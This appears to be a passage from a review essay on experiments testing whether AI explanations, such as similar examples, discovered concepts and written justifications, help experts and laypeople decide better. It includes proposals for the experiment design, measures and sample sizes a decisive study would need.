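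This result therefore depends on the true answers. The impossibility argument discussed earlier applies to explanations that come only from the model, but these also contained information about the truth. In the income task, a program using the same information could have reversed the model's answer whenever the model had misjudged both similar cases. It would have been right in 78 of 104 decisions, compared with 74 for the participants. That rule has an advantage because it comes from the same decisions it is tested on, but its score suggests that people added little to what the model's track record showed.

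Participants' comments give some support to the optimists. One participant had taken a biography for a psychologist's, then noticed that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation, worked out that the organisation had to do with teaching and a book club, and changed the answer to teacher. Another learned from two professors' biographies that references to sophisticated art venues pointed to a professor. From examples, both learned facts about the subject that they could not have learned from highlights on a single biography. By contrast, in five of the eight cases where participants wrongly followed the model on incomes after seeing feature scores, they had been right on their own but said they were unsure and deferred to the model.

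Chen, Liao and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The gain from similar cases over no help was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). No participants saw the model's answer without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much the similar cases helped beyond the answer alone. Other evidence on similar cases is also mixed. According to Chen, Liao and colleagues, Wang and Yin found that similar cases helped people less than feature-based explanations did in deciding when to rely on a model.

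### Identifying mushrooms

Some of the best evidence that explanations can help people with little domain knowledge comes from research on mushroom picking. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments that researchers in Austria designed for participants with no prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI. Participants imagined using an app called Forestly to collect mushrooms for a stew. For each photograph, the app listed the most likely species, with the probability and edibility of each. Participants then said whether they thought the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it.

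The first experiment had 410 participants. Some versions of the app also showed similar photographs and a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. People who saw these explanations made significantly more correct decisions. A short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. The researchers then repeated the experiment at an arts festival, where visitors walked through an artificial forest and scanned model mushrooms. Data from 328 visitors showed that the explanations again improved decisions.

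In the third experiment of *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022) tested the components of the explanations separately on 501 people. One group saw similar photographs, another saw heatmaps, and a third saw heatmaps linked to concepts about mushrooms, based on network dissection, which matches parts of a network to concepts people have labelled. Similar photographs improved decisions the most. All three seemed to work best when they gave people reason to trust a correct prediction or to doubt a wrong one, as when a heatmap highlights the background instead of the mushroom.

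These results count against the strongest version of the sceptical view, because non-experts made better decisions with explanations. A weaker version could still be true, because people could judge these explanations without expertise. Anyone can see whether two mushrooms look alike and tell that an app should base its answer on the mushroom. The participants probably also knew something about mushrooms, since the researchers chose the topic partly because mushroom picking is popular in Austria and Germany. An untrained person would have much less knowledge to use when judging a forest described by a list of measurements.

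The researchers looked through hundreds of predictions to select the mushrooms, and for the third experiment they made sure to include both reassuring and worrying explanations. In ordinary use, a wrong prediction might rarely come with an explanation that looks wrong. The researchers compared the app with and without explanations, so the gains do not show that people outperformed the model.

### Concepts in a game of Blackjack

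*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of concept explanations. In the study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played one game of Blackjack alone and then 14 with advice from a concept bottleneck model. They ranged from novices to skilled players. In Blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. At each move, participants could take a card, stop or surrender, and the researchers compared their choices with the best move according to a strategy guide.

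Two models each predicted named concepts from a picture of the cards: the player's total, whether the player's hand included an ace counted as 11, the dealer's first card, and whether the dealer had more than one card. Each model then used these concepts to suggest a move. The researchers trained one model on ordinary cards, and it was right on 98.9% of test hands. They trained the other on cards with differently designed aces and sevens, so that it would misread ordinary ones, and it was right on 81.3%.

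Some players saw only the suggested move, and others also saw the concepts. A third group could change each concept with a slider and see whether the suggestion changed, and some of them also had heatmaps.

| What players saw besides the suggested move | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, which they did not use | 86.6% | 75.7% |
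| Concepts and sliders, which they used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts, heatmaps and sliders, which they did not use | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Concepts, heatmaps and sliders, which they used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Showing players the concepts as well as the suggested move, rather than the move alone, raised accuracy by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the inaccurate one. The improvement across both models was statistically significant (p = 0.042). Furby and colleagues found no significant improvement among players who used the sliders, compared with either all players who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or players who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195). According to the abstract, closer agreement with the model "did not translate to a significant increase in task accuracy". That is true of the sliders, but it does not fit the improvement from showing the concepts.

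The evidence that concepts help is weaker than it appears from the reported p-value. Furby and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test, which can also detect worse performance, would give p = 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Their test also left out the players with sliders, who saw the same concepts. These players averaged about 83.4%, judging from the overall average of 83.6% and the reported totals, which imply 13 players in each of the eight groups. Players who saw only the suggestion averaged 81.4%, and those who also saw concepts, without sliders, averaged 86.2%. Counting everyone who saw concepts, the gain is 3 points instead of 5. The sliders may have distracted people, or the group that scored 91.0% may have done well by chance.

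It is also unclear whether the concepts helped players judge the model's advice. The accurate model's concepts were right 99.8% of the time, so players had almost no errors in them to catch. Players who saw the concepts agreed with the model on 84.5% of moves, compared with 79.8% for players who saw only the suggestion. Agreeing more often with such an accurate model would raise players' scores even if the concepts only reassured them. If the model played as well in the games as in testing, players would have done even better by always following it.

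Players who used the sliders with the inaccurate model may have achieved complementary performance. They scored 84.3% without heatmaps and 86.6% with them, compared with 81.3% for the model alone and 74.4% for players in their first game. But only 23 people used the sliders across all the groups, and they chose to do so. Players also had the least practice in their first game.

The model's scores come from test hands, and it may have done worse on the hands that participants played. If a player is right on 91.0% of moves and the model is right on 98.9%, they must agree on at least 89.9%. The reported agreement is only 84.5%, so either the model was less accurate in the games or the researchers averaged the two figures differently.

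The choice of concepts is the main limit on what this experiment shows about people without domain knowledge. Humans defined the concepts in advance, and anyone who can add up cards can easily check them. A novice needs to know what to do with a hand of 16 when the dealer shows a ten, and none of the concepts explains that. Nobody had to learn an unfamiliar concept, let alone one discovered by an algorithm. Furby and colleagues are concerned about less knowledgeable users, because they suspect that unsure players simply followed the model.

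### Dermatologists who corrected the concepts

Furby and colleagues also tested 12 doctors (consultants and trainees) with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten photographs as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It classified 70% of the photographs correctly, while the doctors classified 78.3% correctly. All the doctors worked with the model, saw its concepts and had sliders, so the experiment cannot show whether the concepts or the model helped.

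Seven of the doctors, who understood the concepts, tried to correct them, making 93 changes on about 32 of the 120 photographs. The changes often made the concepts more accurate, but they generally did not make the model's answers more accurate, and only 14 of them altered the answer. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors. Even people who understand a concept may therefore be unable to tell how the model uses it.

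The researchers also suggest that using the sliders kept doctors from trusting the model too much. On photographs where doctors changed a concept, their final answer matched the model's original one in 21 of 32 cases (66%), close to the model's accuracy of 70%. On the other photographs, the answers matched in 72 of 88 cases (82%). But the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and they may have done so when they already doubted the model, which would produce the same difference even if the sliders had no effect on trust.

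### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Most of these experiments used explanations that accurately reported something about the model, but explanations can also be wrong. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) notes that few researchers have examined the harm that incorrect explanations might do. The question is more pressing now that language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer.

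*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* that compared how AI explanations affect doctors and laypeople. Primary care physicians and people with no clinical training diagnosed skin lesions from images. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw an AI's answer alone, the answer with an explanation written by a language model, or pictures of similar skin conditions.

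The written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the answer alone or the similar pictures did. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations reduced accuracy by 21.1%, the largest fall of any condition, compared with 14.6% for the answer alone. They also often made people more confident in wrong answers. If the accuracy figures are percentage points compared with unaided decisions, the AI would have to be right in more than 61% of cases for the written explanations to raise laypeople's accuracy overall.

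Physicians were harder to mislead, and they tended to resist explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the answer alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make their confidence better match whether they were right. This is the clearest contrast between experts and laypeople in these experiments, because both groups judged skin lesions with the same kinds of help. It supports the sceptics' claim that people need some knowledge of a subject to use an explanation critically.

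These were written justifications, not concepts extracted from the network, so the result may not apply to a set of prototypes, but it is more relevant to the names that language models now give to discovered concepts. The justifications often relied on features that were ambiguous or hard to see in the image, but laypeople still found them convincing. A layperson who sees a concept labelled "irregular border" might be as easily convinced that the border they are looking at is irregular.

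Concepts could be more useful for finding a systematic flaw in a model than for judging one answer at a time. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some concepts no longer occurred together as they had in the training data. Participants chose which concepts to remove from the model, and their choices worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as retraining the model on new data. But in other studies Furby and colleagues review, concept explanations did worse than alternatives at helping people discover biases or predict a model's answers.

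A person can remove a misleading concept only if they recognise that it is misleading. Most people know that snow is not part of a wolf, so they can object to a network that relies on it. But a layperson looking at the out-of-focus cluster from the colorectal cancer research could easily have taken the blur for a sign of disease.

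## What experiment would settle the question

Researchers have tested most parts of the question, but separately. The skin-lesion experiment compared doctors with laypeople, but gave them written justifications instead of discovered concepts. The leaf experiment used discovered concepts, but asked people to predict the network's answers rather than name the plant family. The grandmasters solved their final puzzles without the model, but the study had no comparison group. A decisive experiment would combine these parts and could produce evidence against any of the four views.

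### Inventing a domain

To score participants, the experimenter needs the right answers, which nobody has in a domain without experts. One solution is to invent a domain and write its rules. The experimenter then knows every answer, and no participant can have studied the subject.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested people on meals for invented aliens, so knowing about food on Earth didn't help. Participants read what an alien was doing, a set of rules about its tastes and a recommended meal, then decided whether the meal fitted the rules. In one example, the rules defined an alien that was coughing or checking the news as "windy", and a windy weekend called for fruit and grains. A second version of the task replaced meals with medicines.

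Of 600 recruits, 452 passed the practice questions. For each newly defined concept, people took about 8 seconds longer on a recipe question and 5 seconds longer on a medicine question, with little effect on accuracy. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people, kept 367, and added two tasks, in which people chose the recommendation themselves or said whether a change in the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong. Each new concept added about 6 seconds, and again no change to the rules significantly affected accuracy.

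People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out wherever it applied. This may not count against the view that machine concepts need new words, because each name appeared only twice in the rules after its definition and every question introduced a new alien, so nobody had a chance to learn a word and benefit from it later.

The main limitation of both experiments is that participants had the rules in front of them. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and changed the alien each time to discourage people from generalising. To test discovered concepts, an experimenter would use one kind of alien, hide its rules, train a network on its choices and extract concepts from the network.

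Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues did something close to this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. When the legs were ambiguous, colour gave a further clue. A network told the animals apart with 96.7% accuracy. The shape of the blocks also influenced its answers, while the background and the animal's posture were irrelevant. Participants had to say whether each of these five attributes mattered to the network, and guessing would give a score of 50%.

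| What participants studied | People analysed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, sorted by the network's answer and confidence | 71 | 80.8% |
| Pictures altered step by step to change the network's answer | 62 | 84.5% |
| Concepts discovered by matrix factorisation | 59 | 32.2% |

People who saw the discovered concepts scored below 50% on all five attributes. Many participants expected the network to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, and the highlighted regions often covered the whole animal. This expectation and the broad highlighting could explain why participants missed the legs, colour and shape, but not why most also picked the background and posture.

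Sixt and colleagues expected the concepts to do badly, because highlighting a region cannot show whether its colour or its shape matters. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). The result is therefore strong evidence against presenting these concepts this way, but much weaker evidence about whether people can learn a machine's concepts at all.

People can usually put the rules they write into words, so an invented domain may leave out the concepts that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim worry about. A program could generate the rules instead, and the experimenter could keep those that people fail to describe. Invented domains also tend to be small. Sixt and colleagues wanted participants to become experts within minutes, whereas a chemist studying an untested compound can draw on years of related knowledge.

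### Borrowing a domain from experts

Researchers can avoid an artificial domain by recruiting people who know nothing about a real one and having experts grade their answers, as in the experiment on retinal scans. In some domains, researchers can grade answers with a formula instead. For example, Americans can start claiming Social Security, the state pension, at different ages, and a published calculator works out which age pays most. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used the task of finding that age in *Beyond Satisfaction* because few people know how to do it and simple explanations can help.

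The material is realistic, but participants bring beliefs about it, some of them wrong. If a discovered concept led people to a better diagnosis than the specialists had made, expert grading would count it as a mistake. The experts could also influence which concepts participants see, since researchers who know the subject will be tempted to drop the ones that look odd. To imitate a domain without experts, researchers would have to choose the concepts by a fixed procedure and use experts only to grade the answers.

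### Waiting for outcomes

Researchers can also ask people to predict something that nobody knows yet. Participants might predict which of two compounds will last longer, and a laboratory would then measure both. Weather forecasts are easier to check, because the answer arrives within a day and there are thousands of cases. Researchers can also use old records instead of waiting for new outcomes, if neither the network nor the participants have seen them. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the first 140 of 200 weeks of a household's electricity use and tested it on the last 60.

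This is the only one of the three sources that works in a true domain without experts, and the experimenter can't leak the answers because nobody knows them. But laboratory tests are slow and expensive, and many outcomes depend partly on chance. If bad luck or measurement error reverses one answer in ten, a gain of 6 percentage points in people's accuracy will appear as only 4.8. If the laboratory measures only the compounds a model is confident about, it will also find few of the model's errors, leaving participants few to catch.

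The three sources have different weaknesses, so a sensible programme would use all of them. Researchers could start with an invented domain, where they can find out why a method fails, and move to real outcomes once the method works.

### The groups to compare

The experiment needs at least five groups, with participants assigned at random. One group works without a model, and another sees only the model's answers. The third sees the answers with ordinary examples, the fourth with examples of a sham concept, and the fifth with examples of the discovered concept. The sham concept is a random direction in the network's activations, which the experimenter presents exactly like a real concept.

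| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Model's answers only, against no model | The value of the advice itself |
| Ordinary examples, against answers only | The value of having more cases to study |
| Sham concept, against ordinary examples | The value of grouping similar cases and calling the group a concept |
| Discovered concept, against sham concept | The value of this particular concept |

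A random direction makes a good sham because its examples can look meaningful. In the toy layer from the first section, the cow scores 4.5 on the direction (0.5, −0.3, 0.8), the tiger 4.4 and the zebra 1.1. If the cow were brown, a viewer could easily conclude that the direction stood for brown or orange fur. According to *Network Dissection* (2017), the default assumption at the time was that most directions in a network would reveal an interpretable concept. One random direction might be useful by luck, so each participant in the sham group should get a different one.

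Comparisons with sham explanations are still rare in this field, but they can change the conclusion. In the Social Security experiment, Shymanski and colleagues divided 189 people into three equal groups, which received no explanation, a sham explanation that added no information, or a real one. Everyone practised on 10 scenarios and saw the correct ages afterwards, then solved 10 more without help. People given real explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given sham ones (p = 0.0025), but the difference from people given none was not significant (p = 0.07). They earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. Participants found the real and sham explanations equally satisfying.

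The same three researchers had earlier taught chess tactics to online workers, as *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes. The sham explanation of a move was "This move is the most advantageous", and the real one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". People given real explanations again did significantly better on the final test than people given sham ones. Both experiments show that non-experts can learn from a useful explanation. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, about ideas people already had, so neither experiment tested a discovered concept.

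A comparison with ordinary examples is just as necessary, because they did much better than discovered concepts in the experiment with Peeky and Stretchy. Every group that gets examples has to get the same number, which is why Sixt and colleagues held it constant.

All groups also need the same information about the correct answers. If only the people with examples saw those answers, their advantage might come from the answers, as it probably did in the experiment on incomes and professions. Researchers could run the experiment twice, once telling everyone the correct answers during training and once telling no one. There is some reason to expect the two runs to differ. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 experiments on people working with AI. When participants learned the outcomes of their decisions, explanations were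 associated with people and AI doing better together than either did alone. When participants didn't learn the outcomes, explanations were associated with worse results than the better partner achieved alone. Feedback wasn't assigned at random across those experiments, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) recommends comparing a machine's explanations with ones that people produce. In an invented domain, the experimenter could do this by adding a group and explaining the rule to them. To test whether machine concepts need new words, one group could see examples of the discovered concept under an invented name, and another could see the same examples under the nearest familiar word. Testing both groups on cases where the familiar concept and the machine's concept give different answers would show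 whether the familiar word had misled people.

### What to measure

| Measure | How researchers would obtain it |
|---|---|
| Recognition | People sort new cases by whether the concept is present, and researchers compare their answers with the network's scores |
| Accuracy with the model | People decide new cases while they can see the model's answers |
| Errors caught | Researchers count how many of the model's wrong answers people override, and how many of its right ones |
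| Accuracy without the model | People decide new cases after the model and the explanations are gone |
| Retention | People take another unaided test some weeks later |

Recognition shows whether the examples conveyed the concept. People's accuracy with the model matters when the model gives advice, and the model errors they catch show whether they did more than agree with it.

For teaching, the important measure is how accurate people are without the model. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) defines the effect of a machine's explanations as the average score on new cases among people who studied the explanations, minus the average score among people who studied only the examples. Neither group can look at its material during the test. In that paper's study, explanations written by language models were not yet good enough to teach people the strategy it tested. *The Past and Future of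 AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a similar test of whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they couldn't before.

People also need time to get used to the model before researchers measure how well they work with it. Furby and colleagues found that both the dermatologists and the Blackjack players changed the model's concepts less often over time. The researchers think people first explored how the model responded and then settled into a way of working. But Blackjack players whose model misread the cards kept making about two changes per hand, which suggests they were correcting real mistakes.

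### Why predicting the model or liking the explanation is not enough

Many experiments ask people to predict the model's answer, or to say whether they trust the model and find the explanation helpful, which is easier than measuring real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these measures lead to the same conclusions as real decisions.

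The participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was designed to be right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, some with the AI's help.

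| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI's answer: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judging the meal: preferred by | 37% | 63% |

When people predicted the AI's answers, a list of ingredients and examples of similar meals worked equally well as explanations. When people made their own decisions, the similar meals helped them avoid far more of the AI's errors. The prediction experiment alone would not have shown this difference. A researcher who relied on the preferences of people making real decisions would have chosen the list of ingredients, even though it left people more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

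Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI's answer forces people to pay attention to the explanation, whereas people making a decision often take mental shortcuts. Interviews seem to have a similar effect. When 11 people talked through their reasoning as they judged the meals, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Asking participants to think aloud can therefore change the behaviour researchers want to observe, so it is best kept out of the main experiment.

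*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* reports that people who saw only the AI's answers were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time, still no better than the 75% the AI was designed to achieve alone. People without the AI scored 46%, so almost any advice would have helped them.

Confidence is another unreliable measure. Lukassen and colleagues added fluent written explanations to an energy forecast and found no improvement on any of five tasks. The explanations raised confidence, and a test with a sham explanation showed that the increase came from the presence of text, not its content. The explanations also seemed to make it harder to spot forecasts based on abnormal data. But the judges were two language models standing in for non-expert readers, so researchers would have to repeat the study with people.

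### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose each participant decides 40 cases with two possible answers, and average accuracy is about 60%. Scores will vary for two reasons. Some people are better at the task than others, and everyone has some good and bad luck. If people's true accuracy differs by a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the variance of their scores is

0.08² + (0.6 × 0.4) / 40 = 0.0064 + 0.0060 = 0.0124

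Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. These two choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the size of each group:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0124 / gain²

Detecting a gain of 6 points (0.06) requires about 54 people in each group, or 270 in five groups. Detecting a gain of 3 points requires four times as many, about 216 in each group and 1,080 in total.

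The smaller gain may be more realistic. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues that taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol. People were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. Detecting the 4.6-point difference between counterfactual explanations and the control group would take about 92 people per group under the same assumptions. Detecting the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of explanation would take about 400 per group.

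Adding more cases helps only up to a point. With 80 cases per person, detecting a 6-point gain still requires 41 people per group, and even with unlimited cases it would require 28, because people would still differ in ability. Researchers who ignore those differences and treat every answer as independent would calculate that 26 people are enough for the original 40 cases. Buçinca and colleagues appear to have made this assumption when they tested the gain from explanations, because the reported statistics match the total number of answers, about 2,000 from 84 people. However, they repeated both experiments and reported the same main results.

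Measuring the share of the model's errors that people catch would require larger groups. If the model is wrong in 10 of the 40 cases, each person provides only 10 answers for this measure, so detecting a 6-point difference would take about 130 people per group. Testing all four comparisons in the earlier table also increases the chance of a false positive. Dividing the significance threshold by four would correct for this, but it would raise the number of people needed to detect a 6-point gain in accuracy from 54 to about 77 per group.

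The next table shows the smallest gain the 40-case test could detect with 80% power, using groups the size of those in earlier experiments. Those experiments used different tests, so the last column reflects only their group sizes.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack (Furby and colleagues) | 13 | 12.2 points |
| Leaves (Colin and colleagues) | About 30 | 8.1 points |
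| Meals, explanations against answers only (Buçinca and colleagues) | 65 and 19 | 8.1 points |
| Retinal scans (Mac Aodha and colleagues) | About 40 | 7.0 points |
| Social Security (Shymanski and colleagues) | 63 | 5.6 points |
| Peeky and Stretchy, concepts against ordinary pictures (Sixt and colleagues) | 59 and 71 | 5.5 points |

None of these groups was large enough to detect a 3-point gain reliably, so a result of "no significant difference" from groups of 13 or 30 does not rule out a benefit that would matter in practice. The four grandmasters are not in the table because they had no comparison group.

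An experiment with 1,000 people and one concept would show only whether people can learn that concept. To generalize about discovered concepts, researchers would have to draw several from a list fixed in advance and give each one to many participants.

### Testing several levels of expertise

In a domain with experts, researchers could run the five groups with participants at different levels of knowledge and see how the benefit of the discovered concept over the sham changes with prior knowledge. With knee x-rays, they might test laypeople, medical students, doctors from other specialties and radiologists.

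If concept explanations helped people about equally at every level of expertise, their benefit would not seem to depend on knowing the subject, and we could reasonably expect some benefit in domains where nobody is an expert. If the benefit shrank to nothing among the people who knew least, sceptics would have good reason to expect little in those domains. Doctors from other specialties are the most informative comparison, because people who study a domain without experts usually have training in a related field.

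Furby and colleagues studied both experts and laypeople, but gave the experts photographs of skin and the laypeople a card game, so nobody can tell how much expertise mattered. Researchers also need to test knowledge directly rather than rely on self-ratings. In the chess experiment with online workers, Shymanski and colleagues found no evidence that people who rated themselves as stronger players did better.

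Radiologists know more about knees than laypeople do, but they may also be more motivated or more used to examining images. An invented domain can remove this problem. The experimenter could teach randomly chosen participants none, one third or two thirds of the rules, then show everyone a concept that covers the remaining rules. Any difference between these participants would come from what they had just been taught. But to detect that a concept helps people at one level of expertise by 6 points more than people at another, researchers would need about 108 people in each group at each level.

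Such a trend might not extend to a domain without experts. Experts can grade an x-ray concept only if some people have already learned it, but a domain may lack experts precisely because its patterns are hard for people to grasp. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. According to the paper, the whole project of interpreting networks depends on the conjecture that they have few important alien concepts. Results from laypeople and radiologists can't test that conjecture, because x-ray concepts that people already use are not alien.

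The model may also be worse in a domain without experts, because there are often fewer known answers to train it on. More of its concepts would then be artefacts, and no expert could remove them. An experiment with x-rays would underestimate this problem if the model had learned from thousands of expert labels.

Researchers could test the extrapolation by using the results from x-rays and invented domains to predict how much concepts will help chemists with untested compounds. They would publish the prediction before running the experiment, then wait for the laboratory results. A correct prediction would be better evidence than another experiment on x-rays.

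### What each result would mean

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| People with no relevant knowledge do better without the model after studying the discovered concept than after ordinary examples or a sham, and still do weeks later | People can learn machine concepts from examples |
| The benefit grows with prior knowledge and disappears among people who have none | Explanations help only people who already know something |
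| People do better without the model, but no better with it | Examples can teach, while sceptics are right about advice |
| People do better with the model, but no better without it | Explanations can improve advice without teaching a lasting skill |
| The sham and the discovered concept work equally well, and both beat ordinary examples | Grouping cases helps, but the discovered concept adds nothing |
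| Examples help only with a new name or a dialogue, and a familiar word misleads people | Machine concepts need new words |
| People cannot recognise the concept, but its scores predict new outcomes | A concept can be a good hypothesis whether or not anyone recognises it |
| People recognise the concept easily, but its scores predict nothing | Recognition is poor evidence that a concept is real |

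The experiment could plausibly find that people become more skilled but make no better decisions with the model, which would surprise neither optimists nor sceptics. Learning a model's concepts can make people more accurate on their own, like the novice who learned to predict a model's answers, but not help them spot its errors. Someone who had learned the concepts perfectly would always give the same answer as the model, and so would catch none of its errors.

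Sceptics would find it hardest to accept complementary performance among people who had no relevant knowledge and never learned the right answers. Chen and colleagues' theorem rules this out if its assumptions hold, so researchers who saw this result should first check whether information about the right answers had leaked to participants, for example because someone who knew them chose the prototypes. If there was no leak, one of the theorem's assumptions would be wrong for that task, most likely the assumption that the model's answer already makes the best use of what it has learned.

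Optimists, in turn, would have to accept the result if several discovered concepts did no better than shams in a well-powered experiment. They could reply that the algorithm had extracted the wrong concepts or that the task was too hard to learn. But if the group given the experimenter's own explanation of the rule learned the task and the people given discovered concepts did not, the task's difficulty could not be the whole reason. Comparing the concepts' scores with the true answers would then show whether the algorithm had failed to find useful concepts or the examples had failed to teach them.
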